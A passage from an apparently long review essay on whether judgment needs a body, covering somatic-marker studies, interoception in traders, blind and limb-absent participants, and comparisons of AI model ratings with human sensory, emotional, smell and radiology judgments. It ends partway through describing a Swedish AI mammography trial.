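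In the first experiment, 44 healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept preferring A and B. The Iowa group then measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, in 12 healthy players and seven patients. It rose in both groups after wins and losses. Only in the healthy players did it also begin to rise before they drew a card, and it rose more before they chose a bad deck.

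In a third experiment, the group regularly interrupted the game to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. The healthy players seemed to favour the good decks before they could say why, and about 30% never worked the game out but still played normally. Half of the patients did work it out and still chose badly. These results looked like good evidence that people know more than they can tell, and that knowledge without feeling is not enough to choose well.

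However, the game tests only part of judgment. Its payoffs are in dollars, so players have to learn which deck pays more but not what an outcome is worth to them. A simple program could play well by trying each deck repeatedly and tracking its average payoff.

### What the players could report

Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the Iowa group's open-ended questions had missed much of what players knew. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), they gave 20 students a more detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The students rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. At every check, most could identify a deck that had served them well so far, and they identified such decks more reliably than they chose them. Another 20 students answered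 the original questions and played about equally well, so the detailed questions probably had not taught anyone the game.

Nearly everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. The two clearest exceptions were a student who seemed to be choosing at random and another who could explain in words what was wrong with the bad decks. Maia and McClelland did not rule out unconscious influences, because being able to report something does not prove it guided the choice. But if players can say which decks are good as soon as they start choosing them, the game is a poor example of tacit judgment.

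The skin responses might also reflect how widely a deck's results swing between winning and losing, because the bad decks in the original game had the largest swings. Tomb and colleagues, whose study both papers discuss, changed the cards so that the good decks had the largest swings. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing them. Damasio's group answered that a marker can be positive as well as negative. If so, as Maia and McClelland point out, the player would need another bodily signal to distinguish the two, and nobody had measured one.

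The link between sweating and success is also fairly weak. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between players' skin responses before a choice and how well they played, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in performance between players. Dunn and colleagues describe a study of 96 students in which only the best third showed stronger responses before choosing bad decks, although the middle third also learned the game.

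In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their theory concerns emotional signals, whether or not players are conscious of them or of how the game works. They considered the patients better evidence than the healthy players, because some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. They argued that these patients lacked the signal that turns knowledge into action.

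Maia and McClelland suggest instead that the patients struggle to abandon a choice that used to pay. Deck B gives nine straight wins of $100 before its first loss, of $1,250, so it looks good at first. When the researchers Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues answered that abandoning a rewarding choice requires an emotional "stop" signal. They may be right, but then we can no longer use the patients' failures to decide between the two explanations. Damage elsewhere in the brain can also impair play. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task*, a meta-analysis of studies of brain injury, cites two studies that found similar impairments regardless of where in the prefrontal cortex the damage was.

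The Iowa group itself notes that emotions sometimes lead to bad decisions. On some tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions choose better than healthy people.

### Patients whose brains receive less feedback

A more direct test is to study people whose brains are intact but receive weaker signals from the body. People with pure autonomic failure lose the nerve connections that produce automatic responses such as sweating and changes in heart rate. Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, found that these patients were unimpaired on the Iowa task. According to Dunn and colleagues, the six patients did better than the comparison group. They also had normal scores for recognising facial expressions and working out what other people were thinking. They scored lower only on a test of attributing emotions, a result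 that Heims and colleagues thought needed confirming.

Damasio's theory can account for this. The patients had decades of bodily reactions to learn from before the illness began in middle age, so their brains might simulate the missing reactions through the "as if" loop. Dunn and colleagues doubt this because scans of 15 people with the illness showed less grey matter in two brain regions that help to represent the body, though that does not prove the loop had stopped working.

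North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the game to people with complete tetraplegia from a neck injury. They expected these players to make riskier choices, but found no significant difference from healthy players in strategy or winnings. Some feedback from the body still reaches the brain after this injury, through hormones and through nerves outside the spinal cord such as the vagus, which carries signals from the internal organs.

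In one study, however, Bechara and colleagues found that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, nerve damage that weakens signals to the brain, were mildly impaired at the game. Bechara's group had published this result only in conference abstracts by the time of Dunn and colleagues' review.

These studies make it unlikely that people need a full set of bodily reactions when they make a choice, at least in a card game. They do not refute Damasio's theory, and Dunn and colleagues doubt that any study of patients could. To refute it, researchers would have to block every route from the body to the brain and also rule out the "as if" loop.

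### Heartbeats on a London trading floor

The best-known evidence for gut feelings outside the laboratory comes from a London hedge fund. Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016), in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, tested 18 male traders who bought and sold futures contracts, usually holding them for seconds or minutes. Each trader silently counted his heartbeats over several short periods, without feeling for a pulse, while a sensor recorded the true number. The score was

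100 × (1 − |actual − counted| / average of actual and counted)

A trader who counted 40 beats when his heart had beaten 50 times would score 100 × (1 − 10/45), or about 78. The traders also averaged about 78, while 48 men of similar age who were not traders averaged 67. Traders with higher scores tended to have made more money over the previous year, and the scores accounted for 27% of the variation in profit among the 16 traders in that analysis. The scores also accounted for 34% of the variation in years of experience. Beginners averaged 69, close to the comparison group, while traders with more than eight years' experience averaged 85. Kandasamy and colleagues suggest that traders with poor bodily awareness tend to lose money and leave.

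The researchers acknowledge that their study of traders cannot establish causation. Successful traders may have more time for sport, for example, and fitter people may sense their heartbeats more easily. Heartbeat-detection scores still predicted profit and experience after the researchers adjusted for body mass index, heart rate and heart rate variability. But the sample was very small for such adjustments, and nobody followed the beginners to see who left trading.

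It is also unclear what the counting task measures. *Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge*, a study that used the same kind of task, acknowledges that people's beliefs, body fat and blood pressure can affect their perception of their heart rate. Someone who knows their usual pulse could score well by estimating the time, without feeling any heartbeats. The traders also took a second test, judging whether a series of tones was in time with their heartbeats, and those scores predicted neither profit nor experience. That result may not mean much, because Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* that this kind of test poorly measures how accurately people sense their hearts.

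Even if bodily awareness helps traders, it may not help them with judgment in the economists' sense. A feeling that a price is about to fall is a prediction, and a machine could make the same prediction from other evidence.

Reviewers still disagree about how much bodily signals contribute to choice. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that there is "rather overwhelming evidence" against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions, and criticises Damasio for extending that role to decisions. *The Mind From Within* disagrees, citing evidence that people who count their heartbeats more accurately have a stronger sense of controlling their actions and plan less impulsively. That evidence is correlational too, and much of it depends on the same counting task.

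### What people blind from birth know about colour

The patients in these studies had usually spent years with the signals they later lost. People blind from birth, however, have never seen a colour, so whatever they know about colour must come from other people or their own reasoning. The philosopher John Locke thought they could learn little this way. A blind person might learn to say marigolds are yellow, he argued, but could believe that "yellow" referred to their texture.

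*Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, by the linguist and cognitive scientist Sean Trott, describes a 2021 experiment by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues. They asked blind and sighted people to name a common colour for various objects and to say how likely two examples of each object were to be the same colour. The sighted people agreed more with one another about the colours. But both groups thought that natural things, such as bananas, and objects whose colour serves a purpose, such as fire engines, were more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. They also gave similar reasons. Some blind people thought that polar bears were black to absorb heat in the cold. They were wrong about the fur, but gave a sensible account of why an arctic animal might have a particular colour.

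An earlier study shows a limit of this kind of reasoning. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people to sort 30 animal names into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' results correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but at only 0.35 for colour.

This was surprising because sighted people found colour easiest to put into words. If blind people had learned mainly from descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. But such inferences give no reason to group a flamingo with a pig, as sighted people did because both are pink.

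Sighted people agreed with each other about colour much more than blind people agreed with them. One sighted person's sorting by colour correlated with the rest of the sighted group's at an average of 0.53, compared with 0.12 for a blind person's. Blind people also made fewer fine distinctions about size, although the two groups' average size rankings were nearly identical.

These results count against the strongest form of the fourth premise, because people can learn a lot through language about things they have never sensed. They also suggest that learners may miss details they can't infer from more general knowledge, even when other people could easily state those details. Similarly, comparisons of models trained on text and images show agreement on broad categories but not on details. However, these studies tested knowledge of facts, not judgments of value. A blind person might know that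 two bananas are probably the same colour and still have little idea how much a sighted friend would pay for a particular shade of paint.

### Recognising hand actions without hands

When people watch someone move, the parts of the brain they would use to make the same movement become active. According to motor simulation theories, people understand the action by mentally imitating it. If so, people who have never had hands should struggle to understand what others do with their hands.

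*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation between individuals, they perceived, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people did. Another study, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, also found that some people born with facial paralysis could efficiently recognise expressions they could not make.

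A larger follow-up by Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, complicated the result. It compared eight people born without complete arms with 27 other people. When an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar, the first group needed no more of the video than the second to recognise them. The researchers then showed only 12 moving dots, which marked the main joints of an actor's body. In this format, the seven people in the first group who had usable legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the comparison group. They did as well as the comparison group on leg actions, with medians of 18 and 17. The eighth person, who also had no legs, did worse on both arm and leg actions. All participants recognised the same arm actions with little difficulty in ordinary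 video.

So people do not seem to need a body part to recognise what it usually does, but having one may help when the evidence is poor. This partly supports defenders of the claim, who expect a learner without a body to fail mainly in unusual cases. However, the group was small and varied. Some members had partial limbs, and one had working hands just below her shoulders. Moving dots are also an unusual sight, though Vannuscorps and Caramazza expect similar difficulties in some hard everyday cases.

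Everyone in these studies had a living body. Those without sight could hear and touch, and those without hands could move other body parts. A brain may compensate for one missing signal by using another, so studies that remove signals one at a time cannot show that people could do without all of them. As Harnad argued, blind people can also relate colour words to things they have sensed in other ways, which a language model cannot do. Blind people's knowledge is therefore good evidence that people can judge visual matters without sight, but weak evidence that a system with no senses could.

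### When researchers repeated the classic experiments

Other evidence for embodiment comes from experiments in which small bodily changes seemed to affect how healthy people think or feel. In a famous 1988 study, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces the face into something like a smile. Wagenmakers and colleagues (2016) repeated the study in 17 laboratories and found almost no effect.

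Coles and colleagues (2022) then tested nearly 3,900 people in 19 countries for *A Multi-Lab Test of the Facial Feedback Hypothesis by the Many Smiles Collaboration*. People felt somewhat happier when they copied a smile from a photograph or moved their facial muscles to form one, but the evidence for the pen method was inconclusive. Facial movements therefore probably affect feelings a little.

Another well-known finding, the action-sentence compatibility effect, failed to replicate. In 2002 Glenberg and Kaschak reported that people respond faster to a sentence when the hand movement they must make matches the movement it describes. Someone reading about closing a drawer, for example, would be quicker to press a button further away. Morey and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre-Registered, Multi-Lab Non-Replication of the Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect*, tried to reproduce this in 18 laboratories,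 with both original researchers taking part. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero. This removes one reason for thinking that people understand sentences by preparing to act them out.

### Misjudging what one will want

People can misjudge what they will want when their bodily state changes, even though they have bodies. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose after lunch, when they were likely to be full, and others in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. Those who chose while hungry picked unhealthy snacks more often, even for a time of day when they would probably be full. When the snacks arrived and the workers could choose again, many who had planned to eat something healthy changed their minds.

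In the earlier example, a meal was worth 10 to Ana when she was hungry and 4 when she was full. Suppose she is hungry now and has to say what the meal will be worth to her next Tuesday, just after lunch. She might say 7 if her present hunger affects her answer. A model whose only information about her hunger was a signal that was right 90% of the time would predict 4.6, which is closer to the 4 that the meal will probably be worth. On Tuesday, though, Ana will be able to feel whether lunch has filled her up, which the model will still have to infer.

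## How closely do models match human sensory and emotional ratings?

To measure how well models infer what people sense and feel, researchers can have people and models rate the same things. The usual score is the correlation between a model's ratings and the average human ratings, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The human ceiling is usually the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the human group. High scores count against the fourth premise, that records of what people say and do cannot contain what the body supplies.

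### Tones, colours and tastes in text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find out how much human text reveals about human senses. They ask readers to imagine reaching a distant planet whose inhabitants have vanished, leaving only a huge archive of text, and to consider how much a visitor could learn from it about what those beings saw and heard.

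A model received written descriptions of two stimuli, such as the frequencies of two notes or the web codes of two colours, and rated how similar they were. It also received three examples with human scores. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with data from people who had heard, seen or tasted the stimuli. The table gives the best reported result for each sense.

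| Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 | not measured |
| Colour | 0.84 | GPT-4 | not measured |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 | 0.63 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 | not measured |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 | not measured |

The score for consonants looks poor but is close to the ceiling, which is low because people disagreed about which consonants sound alike. Without a ceiling for taste or timbre, we can't tell whether those scores reflect the models' failures or people's disagreements. The taste data also covered only ten flavours.

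Some of the high scores may be easier to achieve than they look. The loudness test used eight tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels, so a program could do well by subtracting one tone's decibel level from another's. With pitch, the models reproduced people's tendency to hear notes an octave apart as similar, but they could have learned this from music textbooks. The researchers did rule out simple use of a conversion table. When they shifted the frequencies slightly off the standard notes, GPT-4's correlation was 0.95.

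GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its lead over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.77 when it was shown the colours themselves, 0.79 when it was given their names and 0.84 when it was given their web codes, though the test with images included no examples.

GPT-4 did less well at naming colours. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.59 against English speakers, while two groups of English speakers scored 0.73 or more against each other. It chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 of 330 colours, while people chose it for only 15. It did reproduce a difference between languages. When answering in Russian, it divided blues into a darker and a lighter category, as Russian speakers do.

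*Language captures rich information about perceptibility* compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with sighted adults and adults blind from birth. All of them judged how likely someone would be to see or hear something in a written scenario. The scenarios varied the distance (next to the object, across the street or a block away), whether the person glanced or stared, and features such as the object's size. Blind and sighted people gave very similar answers, which correlated highly with both models' answers. GPT-4 also took account of size, distance and duration much as people did. But both models underestimated how much people can perceive. Correlation does not reveal this error, because a model can rank every scenario correctly while giving estimates that are all too low.

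### From word meanings to movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used a much wider range of concepts, about 4,442 words from "flower" to "justice". They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini questions that thousands of people had already answered. The questions covered seven features that were not directly sensory, such as how exciting or how easy to imagine something is. Another six features concerned senses, including interoception, and five concerned movements of parts of the body. For example, one question was how much people experience a flower by moving their torso.

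Agreement was best on the non-sensory features, lower on the senses and generally lowest on movement. Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people. For all seven non-sensory features, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement, they found no sign that GPT-4 agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other. Together, the other three models met this standard in 9 of 21 comparisons on non-sensory features and in none on the senses or movement.

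The feature closest to judgment is valence, which the survey defined as "value or worth". All four models' valence ratings matched individuals' ratings more closely than individuals' ratings matched one another. This shows that text contains a good deal of information about which things people consider good or bad, but not that a model could assign a payoff to an outcome for Ana, because people were rating words in general rather than outcomes they would experience themselves.

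GPT-4 also matched human ratings of interoception nearly as well as another person did, while the other models fell far short. But these ratings measure how much people experience a concept through sensations inside the body, so a model can do well by learning, for example, that people feel hunger internally, without being able to tell whether a particular person is hungry.

Training on images seems to have helped with visual features. GPT-4 improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with sight, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini and its text-only predecessor PaLM, the figure was 26%. This differs from what Marjieh and colleagues found with colours. Neither study could isolate the effect of images, since the newer models probably differed from the older ones in other ways.

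Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely write about which body parts they use, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, provide some evidence about which is right. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, further on human ratings of English words and tested it on other words. The correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. They trained another version only on Dutch sensory ratings, yet its correlation on English movement ratings rose from 0.11 to 0.35.

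The model still had no body after this training, so much of its original error came from missing or poorly used information. However, it may have learned mainly how people fill in this questionnaire. When Wu and colleagues trained a version on questions and answers about the senses instead of numerical ratings, it did no better than the original on 5 of the 11 features. In the version trained on English ratings, taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the ratings, because people score most words near zero for taste, which leaves little to learn from.

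### What models mention without being asked

A model may give good ratings when asked about a feeling but fail to mention the feeling otherwise. In May 2026, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou) tested this on 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models generally did better. The experiment does not exactly repeat the earlier studies, but it suggests that models from 2026 can rate sensory and emotional features fairly well, though still below the ceiling.

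In another experiment, models listed four properties or situations associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social life, and word associations. They checked whether people and models used each category for the same nouns. The best correlation was 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models did not reliably do better. Models gave more word associations and fewer inner states than people did. A second experiment with different nouns gave almost the same result, 0.37 against 0.92.

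The ceiling of 0.97 measures agreement between two groups. One person's four answers would match the group's pattern less closely, so the gap would be smaller if the ceiling were based on one person. But chance variation does not explain the whole gap, since the models agreed with one another much more than with people.

Defenders of the claim can reasonably say that they would expect this from a system without feelings. But training also seems to play a part. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models were somewhat closer to people before developers trained them to follow instructions. In *The Zero Body Problem*, Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) found something similar in fiction when they compared human stories with stories by 19 models for the same 1,000 prompts. They used lists of words that people had rated for links to the senses and the body. Every model differed from people on at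 least 10 of 12 measures, though the differences were fairly small. Gemini models mostly used more sensory language than people, whereas Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less. If the lack of a body were the main cause, we would expect the models to differ from people in the same direction.

Hicke and colleagues also examined a set of human preferences that developers use to train chatbots. The answers people rejected contained more visual and concrete language than the ones they chose, so training on these preferences could teach a model to avoid such language.

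How people ask the question also matters. In *Using LLMs in sensory service research*, Imschloss, Sarstedt and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o a red logo and a blue logo separately and asked how competent each brand seemed. It rated the red one 3 out of 7 and the blue one 4, without mentioning what the colours suggest. Shown the logos side by side, it said that blue often conveys trust and professionalism. These were single exchanges with no new human group for comparison, so they only illustrate the problem. Someone who asks a model for general advice may get little information about how an outcome would feel, even if the model could have rated the feeling well.

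### Feelings about pictures

In *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (2025), Conwell, Graham and colleagues used 180 vision systems, most of them trained only to process images. People had rated 900 photographs for arousal (how stirring they were), valence (how positive or negative they were) and beauty, and 562 images in a second set for beauty.

The researchers fitted a simple formula that converted the numbers a system produced for each photograph into a rating, using human ratings of all the photographs but one, and then predicted the average rating of the one left out. They repeated this for every photograph. The score was the share of the explainable variation that the system captured, which is the square of its correlation with people divided by the square of the human ceiling. For arousal, the average correlation of 72 systems trained to recognise objects was 0.688 and the ceiling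 was 0.963, which gives

0.688² / 0.963² ≈ 0.51

Across all the ratings, these systems captured about 54% on average. The best system trained only on vision captured 73%.

The average system also came closer to the group's average than most individuals did on arousal and beauty. It was closer than 78% of people on arousal, 74% on beauty, and everyone on beauty in the second set. On valence, the rating closest to judgment, it was closer than only 17% of people.

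Edward Vessel, one of the researchers, concluded in an article from his college, CCNY, that much of what people feel about images "may be less 'emotional' than we think it is". The study shows that photographs contain enough information to predict much of the average feeling, but that does not establish Vessel's conclusion. A formula can predict low ratings for pictures of snakes even if people's dislike of snakes begins with a racing heart.

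A shorter account of the same research, *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect* by Graham, Conwell and colleagues (2024), reports that in the second set, ratings of scenes and landscapes were among the most predictable and ratings of people and art among the least.

In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information captions preserve. They had programs write captions for the 900 photographs and then predicted beauty from the captions alone. The best combination of captions and language model accounted for about 60% of the explainable variation, compared with 83% for a vision system working from the photographs. Short captions therefore lose a good deal of what makes a picture beautiful, as defenders of the claim would expect, but the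 camera image keeps much of it. Longer descriptions written by people might do better than these automatic captions, which also contained mistakes.

### Why arousal is harder

Vision-language models can rate a picture directly, without a fitted formula. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on three sets of emotional pictures, two of photographs and one of AI-generated images. They reported in February that the models captured broad emotional patterns, and later added results for models tested in March.

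Seven of the models rated how strongly each picture would make an average person feel various emotions. Their average correlations with human ratings were between 0.71 and 0.82 on the three sets of pictures. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the seven, did best overall. On the AI-generated images, it reached 98% of the human ceiling for disgust and sadness, but its correlation for arousal was only 0.39, against a ceiling of 0.69. On one set of photographs, its correlation for arousal was 0.74, compared with an average of 0.52 for all seven models.

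This result looks like good evidence for the argument from felt value, because arousal is the most bodily of these ratings. But the systems that Conwell and colleagues tested had no bodies either, and they predicted average arousal better than most people did. The comparison is only rough, because the two studies used different pictures. Conwell's systems also had the advantage of a formula fitted to hundreds of examples of how people use the arousal scale, while Nowicki and colleagues gave their models no such examples. Nowicki and colleagues also point out that "arousal" combines several things, including bodily activation, alertness and a feeling of energy. The models' errors may therefore come partly from lacking information about how the raters interpreted the question.

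The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people would react. On the two sets with seven-point scales, their ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points. Errors of this size could affect a decision. For example, if carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to Ana but a model rated it at 9 for her, the model would advise her to take one whenever the chance of rain exceeded 10%, while her own threshold is 20%.

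### Smell

Smell is a harder test because no simple measurement gives a molecule's smell. *A systematic review of data and models for predicting food flavor* contrasts smell with colour, which people sense with three kinds of cone cell, and with taste, which has five basic categories. Molecules with similar structures can smell different. According to *Hierarchies of smell*, published in July 2026, adding one small group of atoms to a molecule may leave its smell unchanged or remove it completely.

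Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict descriptions of a molecule's smell from its atoms and the bonds between them. In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, they tested it on 400 molecules that were not in its training data. A trained panel smelled each one, and the network's description was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's was. Google's own account of the work, *Digitizing Smell* (2022), adds that the descriptions used 55 labels and that the network could also predict how strong a smell was and how similar two smells were.

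This is one of the strongest results against the fourth premise, because the network had no record of how these molecules smelled. Its predictions were based on measurements and on what people had written about other molecules. But the test used single molecules, whereas food and perfume contain mixtures. Describing a smell is also not enough to judge its worth, since two people can agree that a cheese smells of sweat and disagree about whether they want to eat it.

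Later work suggests that different methods produce similar results. *Grounding olfactory perception in language*, from March 2026, reports that the internal map of a network called DeepNose could predict the map by Lee and colleagues with a correlation of 0.85. This could mean that both networks capture the main dimensions of human smell. But if both learned from human descriptions, neither is an independent check on the other.

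### Matching the average and matching Ana

A network without a nose could describe smells better than a trained panellist because the task was to match the panel's average. That average lacks the quirks of any one panellist, and a network trained on many people's descriptions tends towards what they have in common.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each person's rating of a picture is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs only to that person, and the personal part varies three times as much as the shared part (in variance). Then

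correlation between two people = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

correlation between one person and the average of a large group = 1 / √(1 + 3) = 0.5

A program that always gave the exact group average would therefore correlate at 0.5 with Ana's ratings, twice the correlation between Ben's ratings and hers. It would still miss the three quarters of the variation in her ratings that she does not share with the group.

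Real ratings can come close to this example. In the study by Conwell and colleagues, one person's arousal ratings correlated with the rest of the group's at an average of 0.48, so even a perfect prediction of the group average would account for only about 23% of the variation in such a person's ratings. The average object-recognition system correlated with the group at 0.69. If its errors were unrelated to this person's tastes, it would correlate with their ratings at about 0.69 × 0.48 = 0.33, compared with the 0.23 we would expect between two typical people. So the system may predict Ana's ratings better than a stranger's ratings would, but still predict them badly.

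Some of the difference between Ana's ratings and the average is noise that would change if she rated the pictures again, and nobody could predict it. Some may depend on how she feels that day. The rest is stable. For example, if she nearly drowned as a child, she may give low ratings to beach photographs that most people find relaxing. A model could predict this if it knew about the accident, but estimating the average rating more accurately would not help.

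Nowicki and colleagues ran what they describe as a pilot, giving two models information about individual raters. Age, gender and country alone generally made the predictions worse. Adding the person's emotional state at the start of the session improved predictions of arousal, slightly for one model and moderately for the other, but results for other emotions were mixed. Age and country reveal little about a person's tastes, so the pilot doesn't show how well a model could predict someone's ratings from a long record of what they have said and chosen.

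Whether an average rating is good enough depends on the decision. A hotel choosing a scent for its lobby wants to please most guests, so a model of the average guest could be very useful. For someone deciding whether to have an operation, the average patient's feelings are only a starting point.

### The human bodies behind the data

All of these models relied on people with bodies. Language models learn from text written by people who had tasted lemons and been caught in the rain. Marjieh and colleagues put human ratings in their prompts, Conwell and colleagues fitted their formula to human ratings, and Wu and colleagues trained a model on them. Even web colour codes reflect human eyes, since they specify amounts of red, green and blue light, which suits a species with three kinds of cone cell.

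Models' training data may also include descriptions of the experiments. People in many cultures match the made-up word "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. When Imschloss and colleagues showed GPT-4o such shapes, it made the same matches but also referred to the effect by name, so it may have been repeating a well-known finding rather than making the association independently.

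These results therefore cannot show that sensory judgment could exist without any bodies. A machine with only physical measurements and no human responses could not tell that people enjoy vanilla and dislike rotten eggs. Defenders of the claim can fairly say that the models still depend on human senses.

But opponents of the claim say that a machine can borrow what the body supplies, and each successful prediction is evidence that human records contain some of it. People borrow in the same way, as a cancer doctor does when she learns from her patients. It doesn't matter whose body the information came from when predicting a judgment, as long as the information is accurate and covers the case.

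Borrowing leaves models dependent on people for new experiences. If a drug has a side effect unlike anything patients have described before, somebody has to feel it before a model can learn how bad it is. The odour map shows that a model can sometimes predict a reaction before anyone has recorded it, but it relied on people's descriptions of many other molecules. Lee and colleagues still needed a panel of people to smell the new molecules and check its predictions.

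## Can machines learn skills that experts cannot put into words?

Rating a smell takes only a number, but people show many other tacit skills through what they do, as when a radiologist finds a tumour or a baker makes a loaf. According to the argument from bodily skill, machines will fall short at such work because experts cannot state what they know. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* makes a testable version of this claim, that AI can learn tacit knowledge only after someone puts it into words.

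The Brookings commentary offers indirect evidence from 102 randomised trials of programmes that help people find work, such as vocational training and wage subsidies. Features such as a programme's length and the state of the economy explained about 30% of the variation in results. The commentary suggests that practitioners' tacit knowledge may explain much of the rest, but acknowledges that measurement error and missing variables could also explain it. It also quotes ChatGPT agreeing that it cannot acquire tacit knowledge as people do. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot trained on human text may simply repeat a common opinion. Attempts to train machines in particular skills provide better evidence.

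### Reading X-rays

Polanyi qualified as a doctor before he became a chemist, and Gelwick's *Michael Polanyi and the Philosophy of Medicine* traces much of his theory to that training. Polanyi's book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. The student looks at the shadows in a darkened room while a radiologist comments on them to assistants. At first the student can see only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and the experts seem to be making things up. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student stops noticing the ribs and starts to see the lungs, and eventually scars and signs of disease.

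Polanyi (1962) explains in *Tacit Knowing* that a teacher can point to examples, but the pupil has to find what they have in common. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher was unable to say. In another of Polanyi's examples, which Gelwick retells, a psychiatrist's students saw a patient have a rare type of fit and could not agree whether it was epileptic. The psychiatrist told them that it was, but said that he couldn't tell them how to recognise one and that they would have to learn from experience.

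Radiologists still describe their work this way. Isegoria's *They weren’t cogitating, recollecting, differentiating* quotes one who was looking for stroke damage on a brain scan. He said he looked for signs on one side that were missing on the other, but he had ignored plenty of other differences between the two sides. When the interviewer asked how he had narrowed his search to one area, he said it was "partly subconscious".

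Polanyi's student, though, learns from pictures and from what an expert says about them, without touching the patient. A neural network can train on both the pictures and the expert's comments.

Laserson, Lantsman and colleagues (2018), in *TextRay*, trained a network to predict findings from chest X-ray images. They listed the 40 most common findings in more than two million written reports. They then labelled a fairly small set of sentences by hand to work out which findings the reports mentioned, which gave them 959,000 examinations for training. The researchers compared the network with a team of radiologists on 12 findings. On most of them, the radiologists agreed more with the network, on average, than with one another.

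In the reports, the radiologists gave their conclusions but did not explain how they had recognised each disease. The network still learned to recognise many of the same diseases, so the Brookings claim is wrong about this kind of skill.

Agreement with radiologists is a limited measure of success, however, because a network can do well by coming close to the average reading, as with descriptions of smells, and because the radiologists may be wrong. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* traces how the idea of the fallible radiologist emerged between 1947 and 1960, when Polanyi published his X-ray example. A better test compares each reading with what doctors later found. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) did this for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Working alone, the AI system outperformed all six radiologists in one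 comparison. These were past cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the system's answers.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI support or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that the software had learned from more than 200,000 examinations. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted anything suspicious. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

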